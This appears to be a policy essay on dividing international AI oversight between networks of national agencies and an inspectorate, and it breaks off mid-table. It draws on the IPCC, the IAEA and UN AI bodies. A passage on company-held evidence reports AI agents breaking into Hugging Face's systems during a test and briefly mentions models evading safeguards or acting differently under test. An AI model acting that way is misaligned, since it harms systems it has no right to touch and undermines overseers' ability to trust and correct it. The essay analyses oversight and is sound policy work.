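# Dividing international AI oversight between a network of national agencies and an international inspectorate

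## The two kinds of body and the six functions

International oversight of advanced AI is the work governments do together to learn what the most capable AI systems can do, agree on rules for the companies that build them, and check whether everyone follows those rules. Governments have not yet settled which bodies should do most of this work. Proposals range from a small office that passes documents between national regulators to a group of inspectors who can enter data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies build or run their AI. The practical question is which of these jobs national agencies can do together and which need an international staff.

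International inspectors need a treaty or something close to one, a budget, and the consent of states that would rather keep foreigners away from their commercial and military secrets. National agencies can start cooperating within a month. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, consulted governments widely and reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. But if national agencies do a job that needs independent staff, rival governments probably won't believe their reports.

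### Four features that separate the two

A *network body* is an international body in which national agencies do the work and a small office coordinates them. An *inspectorate* is an international body with its own staff, a legal right of access and the power to issue its own findings.

| | Network body | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | National agencies and research institutions, which lend their people to the task | The international body |
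| Who holds the right of access | Each national agency, at home, under its own country's law | The international body, under an agreement that the state has signed |
| Who signs the findings | The participating agencies or governments, jointly | The international body, whether or not the state concerned likes them |
| Who pays | Each state pays its own people; a small common budget covers the office | Member states fill a common budget, and the body pays its staff from it |

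The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an example of a network body. Scientists with jobs elsewhere write its reports, and its member governments approve them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an example of an inspectorate. It sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites and draws its own conclusions about whether a state is meeting its obligations.

Two terms relate to the bottom row of the table. A *secretariat* is the permanent office that runs an international body's meetings, documents and budget. An *in-kind contribution* is staff time, facilities or data that a state supplies instead of money. Network bodies rely largely on in-kind contributions, which is why they appear to cost so little.

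In practice, both types are more mixed than the table suggests. The IAEA has no general right of access. Its routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow, and it can send samples to certified laboratories in member states as well as to its own. Aviation mixes the types differently. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments apply its safety standards but does not audit the industry. ICAO acts as an inspectorate for national regulators, which in turn oversee the airlines.

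### Terms from AI and from arms control

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. General-purpose means that one system can write, program, analyse data and do much else, whereas older AI systems did a single task. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the model be capable enough to pose risks to public safety. Under either definition, today's frontier models will soon be ordinary ones, so any body that oversees frontier models has to keep revising which models it covers.

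*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train an AI model (build it by adjusting it over vast amounts of data) or to run it afterwards. The usual units are operations (FLOP) and chip-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). Governments are interested in compute because it depends on physical chips, which sit in buildings and draw electricity, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

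A *national AI institute*, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU had set up institutes or offices devoted to AI governance by 2024. Some national AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

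The remaining two terms come from arms control. A *declaration* is a formal statement by a state or company of what it holds or does. *Verification* is checking, by someone other than the declarer, that the declaration is correct and complete. The IAEA likens part of this to a bank audit. The inspector compares a plant's records with the state's reports, then checks that the material is physically there.

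A company's declaration of its AI chips can be correct without being complete. Suppose it declares 50,000 chips at one data centre. An inspector can check that number by counting them, but the count will not reveal another 20,000 chips in a building the company left off the form. The IAEA met the same difficulty in nuclear inspections. To give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones, it relies on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary legal document under which states grant it wider access to information and sites.

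### The six functions

Six functions cover the oversight work that governments and researchers have proposed.

- *Scientific assessment* gathers the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause, and produces periodic reports. Governments use them as a common set of facts, so that negotiators can argue about policy without first arguing about the science.
- *Safety standards* are written minimum rules for how developers test, secure and release frontier models, together with reviews of whether national regulators apply them. Regulators and developers use the rules; other governments use the reviews to decide how far to trust a foreign regulator.
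- *Shared evaluations* are structured tests of a model's abilities and behaviour (whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon, for instance) that several countries run by common methods. They produce methods and test results, which national AI institutes, regulators and the developers themselves use.
- *Incident reporting* collects accounts of AI failures and misuse, and produces warnings and a shared record. Regulators and developers use both to stop the same thing from happening again elsewhere.
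- *Compute accounting* collects declarations of who holds AI chips and how much compute they use, and compares them with other evidence. It produces a running account that governments can use to spot large-scale AI development outside the rules.
- *On-site verification* sends people into data centres and laboratories to check declarations in person. It produces findings that a site does or does not match what its owner declared, and the other parties to an agreement use these to decide whether to stay in it.

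Compute accounting is probably the least familiar of these. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued for something like it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. He wanted AI developers and compute providers to report internationally so that governments could detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024).

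Many proposals also include building AI jointly or sharing its benefits with poorer countries. Those may be good ideas and may help persuade states to join, but they are not oversight.

### Where the question came from

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the record of other international regimes to consider whether the international governance of AI can stay fragmented or needs a central organisation. The debate narrowed in spring 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea.

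*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from functions, and lists eight. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. The paper then groups the eight into four model institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI for scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization for standards and possibly monitoring, a Frontier AI Collaborative for access, and an AI Safety Project for research.

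*International AI Institutions*, a later literature review by Maas and Villalobos, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits.

The interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, launched in December 2023 (UN, 2023), centred on seven functions. Klein and Patrick noted that it left open whether separate institutions or a network of them should carry these out. The final report of September 2024 ordered the functions by institutional "hardness", from softest to hardest: horizon-scanning and scientific consensus; interoperability with international norms; mediation of standards; help with the development and use of AI, including cross-border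 testing of models; collaboration on data, compute and talent; reporting and peer review; and the elaboration of norms, with compliance and accountability. The advisory body also reported feedback that the harder work of monitoring, verification and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for building institutions to do it. It recommended a small AI office within the UN Secretariat and, for the time being, no agency.

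The six functions match these lists only roughly.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Building consensus | Scientific consensus-building | Horizon-scanning, scientific consensus |
| Safety standards | Setting standards, supporting implementation | Norm-setting; coordination of regulation | Interoperability; mediating standards |
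| Shared evaluations | Part safety research, part monitoring compliance | No model of its own | Cross-border testing |
| Incident reporting | No function of its own | Stabilisation and emergency response | Reporting and peer review |
| Compute accounting | Controlling inputs | Enforcement | None: compute is a resource to share |
| On-site verification | Monitoring compliance | Enforcement | Compliance and accountability |

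The middle rows are the awkward ones. Even a single list can put them in different categories. For example, Maas and Villalobos discuss one proposal for a global incident database under scientific consensus-building, but early warning of emergencies under stabilisation.

### What a list of purposes leaves open

All of these schemes sort the work by purpose. The 2024 white paper on AI governance from the UN's coordinating board of agency heads does the same, with headings such as scientific consensus, norm-setting and regulatory coordination (UNSCEB, 2024). Sorting by purpose helps reveal work that nobody is doing, but it doesn't show a government who should do it.

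Monitoring compliance is the clearest example of the problem. Ho and colleagues count it as one function but describe several very different ways to do it. States can simply report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, go further and check whether governments have adopted the right regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them. An international body could go further still and detect and inspect large data centres. A body with no inspectors could therefore perform this function, and so could one made up mainly of inspectors. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the functions could be split among institutions in more than one way.

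The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues makes the difference explicit. It would certify states, not companies, and other states would refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified states. National regulators would apply the standards and deal with the developers. Trager and colleagues prefer this to the IAEA's approach for two reasons: states with leading AI companies would worry less about their technology leaking out, and a regulator on the spot can respond quickly to a violation. The organisation could also monitor companies directly, as a service to states that want it. Companies would then answer to a national regulator in some countries and to international staff in others, with the same standards and purpose.

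The UN's ranking of functions by hardness comes closer than the other schemes to showing who has to carry out each function, but it measures only how much a function demands of states. It places reporting and peer review second from the hard end, yet national officials review one another, which makes peer review a natural job for a network body. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI itself praises FATF for doing it flexibly and without a treaty. The Advisory Body's list of jobs for a possible future agency has a similar weakness. It places writing safety standards beside verifying compliance with international obligations, although the International Organization for Standardization already produces standards through some 170 national standards bodies.

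A later paper, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), examined which of nine policy areas deserve international treatment. It looked for harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to laxer jurisdictions, governments with unequal capacity, and a need for national systems to work together. It found strong benefits in internationalising several areas, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of compute providers, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and the distribution of chips. These are good reasons for governments to cooperate, but they don't settle whether to do so through a network or an inspectorate.

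A function's purpose is still a fair first guide to which kind of body should perform it. Few people would give a panel writing a scientific report a legal right to enter buildings, whereas verifying a site in person requires entering it. Purpose is least helpful for functions between these two, such as testing models. An American institute testing an American company's model and a Chinese institute testing a Chinese company's model may have the same purpose and method, but whether officials in either country believe the other's result depends on who employed the testers and what the company let them see.

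## How to tell whether a function needs independent staff

The main benefit of independent staff is credibility, so they are worth their cost where governments would otherwise doubt one another's reports and have no cheaper way to settle the doubt. Four questions help identify the functions that meet these conditions.

1. Would a state or its companies gain from a false or incomplete report?
2. Could others detect the problem from outside?
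3. Does the work need entry to premises, hardware or secret model data?
4. Would the work be much cheaper or more consistent if one body did it once for everyone?

This test combines ideas from several scholars' research on arms control, trade, pollution and banking, most of it older than today's AI, so it is more useful for organising an argument than for settling it.

### Who would gain from a bad report

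Companies lobby their regulators, and regulators answer to politicians who want those companies to do well. Law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier studied how these pressures affect networks of national regulators, including the Basel Committee, through which national bank supervisors agree on common standards. He summarised the results in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), written for the law blog Opinio Juris.

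Verdier argues that regulators enter negotiations wanting the standard that suits their own industry. A trade minister could give way on farm goods in return for a concession on cars, but a bank supervisor usually has only banking to bargain with. The negotiators therefore tend to weaken the standard or adopt whichever one the powerful states prefer. Each regulator then faces pressure at home to apply the standard loosely, and the network cannot monitor or enforce it.

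The rules on bank capital, the bank's own money that it holds against losses, followed roughly this pattern. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded national regulators to apply the rules more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it.

Networks did much better where governments wanted the same thing, such as catching securities fraudsters who operate in several developed markets. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, identified five objectives of cooperation between financial regulators. Regulators largely succeeded at helping one another with supervision and enforcement, and at harmonising rules that hindered cross-border finance. They did poorly at raising standards in states that resisted, keeping bank safety rules strict, and stopping states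 from acting alone when this made everyone worse off. When an international bank fails, for instance, each state often seizes what assets it can for its own creditors.

In *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), another contributor to the blog disagreed, crediting networks with many achievements, including bank capital rules, accounting standards and agreements to recognise one another's drug regulation. The last two fit Verdier's account well enough, since regulators and companies in many countries gain from them. The two sides read the history of bank capital differently because the standards rose before they slipped. The slipping is the bigger worry for an AI agreement between rivals.

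Verdier writes about lax enforcement rather than false reporting, but lax enforcement can easily lead to false reporting. A regulator who has been lenient with a company at home has little wish to tell other countries about it.

### Whether anyone else would notice

A temptation to misreport matters less if others would recognize a false report. A state that has signed a treaty knows far more about its own compliance than its partners do. Its partners can hire someone to check, but sometimes they don't need to, because whoever the breach hurts will notice and complain. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, used this idea to explain why some treaties have inspectors and others have very little central monitoring.

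In Dai's account, victims can monitor violations with little effort only if they can see both the harm and who caused it. An exporter shut out of a foreign market knows both immediately. A fishing fleet can see that the fish are disappearing but not whose boats took them. A state whose neighbour is secretly building a weapon may notice nothing. Dai also considers whether governments want to protect the victims, and the two factors together produce four monitoring arrangements.

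| | Victims can easily see the breach and its source | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Governments want to protect the victims | Victims notice and their governments complain (trade) | The treaty organisation monitors (nuclear weapons, International Monetary Fund loans) |
| Governments do not, or only partly | Victims and campaign groups (human rights) | Campaign groups (much of the environment) |

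The right-hand column covers cases where outside detection fails, and Dai found strong central monitoring in only half of it. Many environmental treaties need such monitoring as much as the nuclear treaty does, but governments that want to shelter their own industries don't pay for it. These treaties rely instead on self-reporting, and often get very little of it. Dai cites a US government survey of seven environmental treaties, in which only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. Dai was explaining which arrangements governments choose, not claiming that these catch the most cheating. The four-question test is about what a function needs, so using it can lead to a recommendation for an inspectorate that governments then refuse to fund.

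### Getting inside

Some facts can only be checked on site. According to Dai, nuclear inspectors may check the location, identity, quantity and composition of nuclear material, and they can't do all of that remotely. For AI, the equivalents of the nuclear plant are the data centre, its chips, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

Entry is also what states are most reluctant to grant, because anyone checking one thing at a site can usually see others.

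A function that requires entering a site doesn't necessarily need international staff. National officials inspect banks, factories and kitchens under their own country's law, and other states mostly accept this. A problem arises when people abroad rely on the results but don't trust the inspectors.

### Doing the work once

Abbott and Snidal's *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (1998) attributes the usefulness of formal organisations to centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that one permanent body does work that states would otherwise each repeat or do in incompatible ways. Independence means that the body can act with some autonomy and so be accepted as neutral.

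People often confuse centralisation with independence because well-known organisations have both. A shared office that maintains a database and a common reporting form is highly centralised but needs hardly any independence, because it does not judge anyone.

Whether a function needs independent staff also depends on the number of states involved. Two states that distrust each other can inspect each other, which takes two sets of inspections. If twenty states all want to inspect one another, they need 380 sets, against twenty for a single inspectorate. Dai argues more generally that the more parties a treaty has, the more efficient it is for the treaty organisation to do the monitoring. The people checking a report need to be independent of whoever made it, and in a small agreement the other side's officials may meet that requirement.

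### Reading the answers together

A function needs independent staff if a state or its companies would gain from a false report and nobody outside could detect it. Even a true report is then weak evidence, because an honest state and a cheating one would submit much the same form, and only someone who works for neither the state nor its companies can tell them apart.

The powers those staff need then depend on whether they need entry. A small analytical unit might be enough if they can work from satellite images, sales records or data that a state sends them. If they have to inspect something directly, they need a legal right of access agreed in advance, because a state with something to hide will not let them in on request. That right makes the body an inspectorate.

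If the answer is yes only to the question about doing the work once, a shared office is enough. Either nobody has a reason to lie or lies would come out anyway, so the only benefit is avoiding duplicate work. If a report is tempting to falsify but easy to check from outside, as with trade barriers, governments can rely on complaints from those affected, as long as there is somewhere to file them.

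Whether a function needs independent staff is a matter of degree and depends on who reads its reports. A British official may accept an American agency's report that a Chinese official would not, and the reverse may be true of a Chinese agency's report. The same work can therefore be done well by a network of national agencies among allies but need an inspectorate once rivals join.

The fact that governments use a network for a similar job is only modest evidence that the network does it well, because governments choose loose arrangements for many reasons. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, found that informal bodies take the place of formal ones when states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Ambiguity and weaker enforcement are drawbacks in a body that checks on people. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence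 of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that such bodies often exist because they let regulators in powerful states keep their autonomy and help politicians get around opponents at home. Verdier gives a historical reason. When national regulators began to face cross-border banking problems in the 1970s, they had no authority to create formal institutions, so they built networks, and the networks stayed.

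### Why "international" does not mean "inspectorate"

Dennis and colleagues' study of nine policy areas is the closest existing work to this test. It found a strong case for international governance in five of them: model evaluations, incident monitoring, the oversight of compute providers, content provenance (records of where an image, recording or text came from) and protocols for managing risk.

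The four factors behind the ranking don't show that the five strong areas are jobs for a new agency. One factor is the need for national systems to work together. Content provenance clearly needs international agreement, because a label that marks a video as AI-generated is of little use if phones in the next country can't read it. But the agreement needed is on a format, which people can write without entering anyone's building. Uneven capacity is similar. If some governments can't test models, others can train their staff or share results with them.

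The remaining two factors come closer to the test. If companies can move to whichever country has the laxest rules, governments have a motive to be lax and to keep quiet about it, as Verdier's bank regulators did. When harm crosses borders, foreigners have a reason to care whether a report is true. But the need for independent staff depends on whether foreigners could find out for themselves, which neither factor covers. Compute providers and content provenance can therefore both belong on the international list and still need very different bodies.

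### Two cases from outside AI

Air-quality data and a ban on a secret weapon both call for international cooperation, and the test sends them in opposite directions.

| Question | Air-quality data | Ban on a secret weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false report? | Some | Very large: the cheater alone has the weapon |
| Detectable from outside? | Mostly: neighbours can measure the air that reaches them | Rarely, until the state tests the weapon |
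| Entry needed? | No: instruments can stand in the open | Yes: the material is inside guarded plants |
| Better done once? | Yes: one method and one database | Yes, once there are many parties |
| Body | Shared office | Inspectorate |

The nuclear case is the clearer of the two. Dai notes that a state's nuclear activities are usually classified, so even citizens who want to expose them often can't. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons work essentially out of public view for twenty years, from building the bomb to dismantling it. Other governments badly want to know about such work, and some are willing to pay much of the cost of inspections. For these reasons, IAEA inspectors check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them.

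Countries' air quality data are harder to check when they include emissions as well as readings. If a country falsely reports clean air on its border, a neighbour with a monitor will soon object. But pollution is hard to trace to its source, so a country may get away with understating what its power stations emit, and it has a motive to do so because cutting emissions costs its industry money.

Europe's treaty on cross-border air pollution shows how a light arrangement deals with this. Dai, drawing on research from the early 1990s, reports that the treaty body took its information directly from governments and did not try to fill gaps or correct misleading figures. Campaign groups did some of that work, and began checking the Greek and Soviet reports for inconsistencies. The test therefore supports a shared office for the readings, but for emissions it suggests that a small independent unit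 comparing declarations with measurements would have been useful.

Dai warns against copying arms-control inspections into environmental treaties, because governments in those treaties are ambivalent about learning the truth. The warning applies to AI too, since governments that want their own AI companies to win may well agree to oversight and then underfund it.

### Two objections

Independent staff can be captured or fooled. An international body depends on its members for money, and the states most willing to pay for its monitoring are also the best placed to pressure it. Its staff also have an interest in keeping their jobs and enlarging their budget, and a steady supply of suspicions would help with both. Inspectors under many disarmament treaties check what states declare, but Dorn and Scott (2000) point out that such basic inspections do not always detect a breach. They recommend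 routine inspections of every party on equal terms, so that nobody can complain of discrimination, and deeper investigations where there is credible evidence of cheating.

This objection is correct, and it makes an inspectorate less valuable but still useful. Without one, a government would have to rely on a report from the party under suspicion. An inspector may miss something, but a state that is cheating will leave it out on purpose. The objection does matter for design, because an inspectorate loses much of its value if its whole budget comes from two or three governments or if its inspectors see only what the host has listed.

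The other objection is that rivals don't need a neutral body because they already spy on each other. This has worked before. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on what the texts called "national technical means", which in practice meant each side's own satellites and sensors. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the phrase to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Where two powers can see enough of each other, the answer to the question about outside detection changes to yes, and they can do without inspectors.

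But most other countries have no such satellites and would have to take a great power's word for what it saw. A rival's accusation, like a suspect's declaration, comes from a party with a stake in the answer, and the accuser often can't show its evidence for fear of revealing how it got it. Intelligence may well be enough for an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, but it is a poor basis for one that asks fifty other governments to act on the findings.

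## Scientific assessment

Scientific assessment is the easiest of the six functions to leave to a network body. The main difficulty is that companies hold some of the most important evidence about AI and haven't published it.

### How experts make an assessment

1. Scoping. Somebody decides which questions the report will answer. This can matter as much as the findings. The UN limits its AI panel to non-military matters, for example, so the panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons.
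2. Choosing authors. Somebody picks the writers and checks them for conflicts of interest. Scientists care most about expertise, while governments also want to see their own region among the names.
3. Drafting and review. The authors read the research, write chapters and send them to outside specialists, and often to governments, companies and campaign groups as well. The authors then decide which comments to accept.
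4. Approving the summary. Few ministers read a whole report, so most of the argument is over the wording of the summary. Either the authors or the governments have the last word on it.

At the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules of procedure. Each cycle of reports takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later.

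All four steps can rely on published research. Gathering new evidence, by contrast, means testing a model, surveying its users or asking a company for its records. Readers can check a summary by looking up the studies it cites, but repeating a test requires access to the model.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. Its writing team has more than 30 members, most of them from universities and research groups.

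Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report discusses. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. None of these reviewers can block any of the content, because the writers have full discretion over it.

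The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nine of the secretariat's fourteen members work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Almost everyone else involved has a job elsewhere. The arrangement is close to a network body, except that one government hosts most of the secretariat and could presumably close it.

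### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a formal mandate. The General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Inquirer reported that the Secretary-General chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates and that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States and China have two members each. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

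The panel must produce one report a year, which should be useful to policymakers without recommending policies. It can add shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees fit. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days.

The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report for the first dialogue, in Geneva that July. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. It covers subjects from farming and schools to cyberattacks, and the panel's central warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Members affirmed broad agreement with the text but did not each have to endorse every point. Staff from several UN bodies support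 the panel, and Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or in-kind support. The panel announced on its *Preliminary Report* web page that its next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

In 2024 it was unclear whether both the British-led report and the UN's assessment were needed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues observed in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the report had a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate, while the UN had not yet decided the main features of its assessment. The two have since divided the subject. Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition of the British-led report to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, copyright and the environment, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

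The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* overlap. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report for several of its main claims.

### Applying the test

Both groups mainly summarise published research. In its resolution, the General Assembly asks the panel only to synthesise and analyse "existing research". Bengio and colleagues did draw on new forecasts by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute, but forecasting doesn't require access to secret information. The test gives different results for summarising published research and for work that uses unpublished company records.

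| Question | Summarising published research | Using company records |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false report? | Some: governments and companies like flattering conclusions | Large: the records may show that a product is dangerous |
| Detectable from outside? | Yes: anyone can read the cited studies | Rarely, unless someone leaks the records |
| Entry needed? | No | Access to secret data, but seldom to buildings |
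| Better done once? | Yes: one review of a very large literature | Yes: each company answers one set of questions |
| Body | Network body | Network body, plus a few independent staff to handle the data |

A network can assess published research because governments can check its work. A government that suspects an author from a rival country of playing down a risk can ask its own scientists to read the same papers. Authors can therefore keep their jobs at national institutions, while a small office organises the meetings, reviews and editing. The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, so most governments can find a member they trust to tell them whether the summary is fair.

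### Evidence that only companies hold

Published research leaves out much of what matters most. Companies test models for months before releasing them, and use some internally to write code or do research. Outsiders usually learn about this only if a company chooses to publish it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. The panel also reported that private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, so universities can't fill the gap with their own models.

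The panel faced this problem in its first thematic brief. Between May and July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's finding that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. OpenAI's own records would be the best evidence of how that happened, but the General Assembly gave the panel no power to ask for them.

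A legal right to request data would probably give an assessment body most of the information it needs without inspectors. Companies already have test results for unreleased models, logs of security incidents and figures on how their staff use AI. National regulators have authority over these companies and could require them to share this information. The assessment body could write one questionnaire for all developers, and each regulator could put it to its own companies under its own law.

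A company could still leave out something embarrassing, but this matters less than in an arms-control agreement, where one missing item might be the entire breach. An assessment aims at a fair general picture, so one company's omission does limited damage if the others answer honestly. The office can also compare answers from companies doing similar work and ask about the differences. If a company claims that none of its models has ever evaded a safeguard, and four competitors each report several cases, the office should ask about it.

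Confidentiality is a harder problem. The case for a network body depends on readers being able to check its sources, which they can't do if only the authors have seen the records. Some authors also shouldn't see them. The Council on Foreign Relations has pointed out that four of the UN panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. No developer will hand its records to a competitor's employee. The office would therefore need a few analysts of its own, with no ties to any developer and a legal duty of secrecy, who could publish combined figures, but this would be a much smaller step than creating an inspectorate.

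A right to request evidence also doesn't help when the evidence doesn't exist, as when nobody has tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Producing that evidence is work for evaluators. The panel describes tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can apply these to a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access.

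The main obstacle is political. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the right would have little effect unless Washington and Beijing both enforced it. The US government has already objected to the panel. The Inquirer reported that the US representative, Lovelace, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and criticised the way the UN had chosen the panel's members. A voluntary version could start sooner. The panel could send out its questions and publish a list of the companies that answered, which would at least give the others a reason to explain why they had not.

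### Who approves the text

Critics of the IPCC model say that letting governments approve a text also lets them weaken it. Both AI efforts avoid this by giving governments no vote on the wording. The choice was contentious at the UN, where developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

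Governments can easily ignore a report they had no part in. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the UN dialogue's work on safety. In their Fortune article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complained that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel between the two groups before May 2027.

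Such a channel wouldn't require governments to approve the science. The General Assembly has already asked the co-chairs of the second dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Diplomats can debate that document without changing the experts' report.

Scientific assessment can be political even when governments are kept out of it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the Hugging Face brief. They argue that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a flaw in the model, when OpenAI's lack of oversight was at least as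 much to blame. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, raised a financial concern, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

An inspectorate would have the same trouble, since its staff would also have to choose definitions and find donors. Having more than one expert report is a better remedy, because readers can see where two groups disagree about the same studies and can more easily spot a slanted summary by comparing it with a fair one. Bengio's role in both of the main reports currently weakens this check, and a third group with different leaders would strengthen it.

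### Whether assessments can keep up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure in an annual report would be three to eight times too low by the next report. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, task length would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

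Both groups publish interim work to deal with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update on safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in November 2025, between the two full editions. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in came out on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the incident ended.

The panel's thematic briefs are faster to produce than its annual report, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the Hugging Face brief as an "advance unedited version". Less scrutiny seems acceptable for timely advice about a single incident, as long as nobody mistakes the advice for a settled finding. The panel could help by stating on each brief who reviewed it before publication.

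## Safety standards and the checking of national regulators

A network of national experts can write a safety standard, but only governments can adopt it in law. Deciding who should check that companies follow it is harder, because regulators who check companies in their own country may need checking themselves.

### Writing standards

National experts already write many standards together. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, and Trager and colleagues counted more than 24,500 ISO standards in 2023. On the Basel Committee, the officials who write the rules also apply them at home. They wrote common rules on bank capital but had no way to make one another follow them.

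ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission share an AI committee, SC 42. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), SC 42 has produced documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, the type of system behind modern AI. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, was still a draft when Trager and colleagues wrote, and was published in December 2023. These standards mostly concern AI in general and don't set the point at which a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

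The 2024 paper lists several reasons why SC 42 may struggle to go further. SC 42 takes up only what its members propose, and it usually revises a standard every five years, which is a long time in AI. It also sells most of its standards instead of publishing them freely. The paper therefore proposes a central role for national AI institutes, because they employ technical staff, belong to governments and already work with one another. It compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help.

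| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
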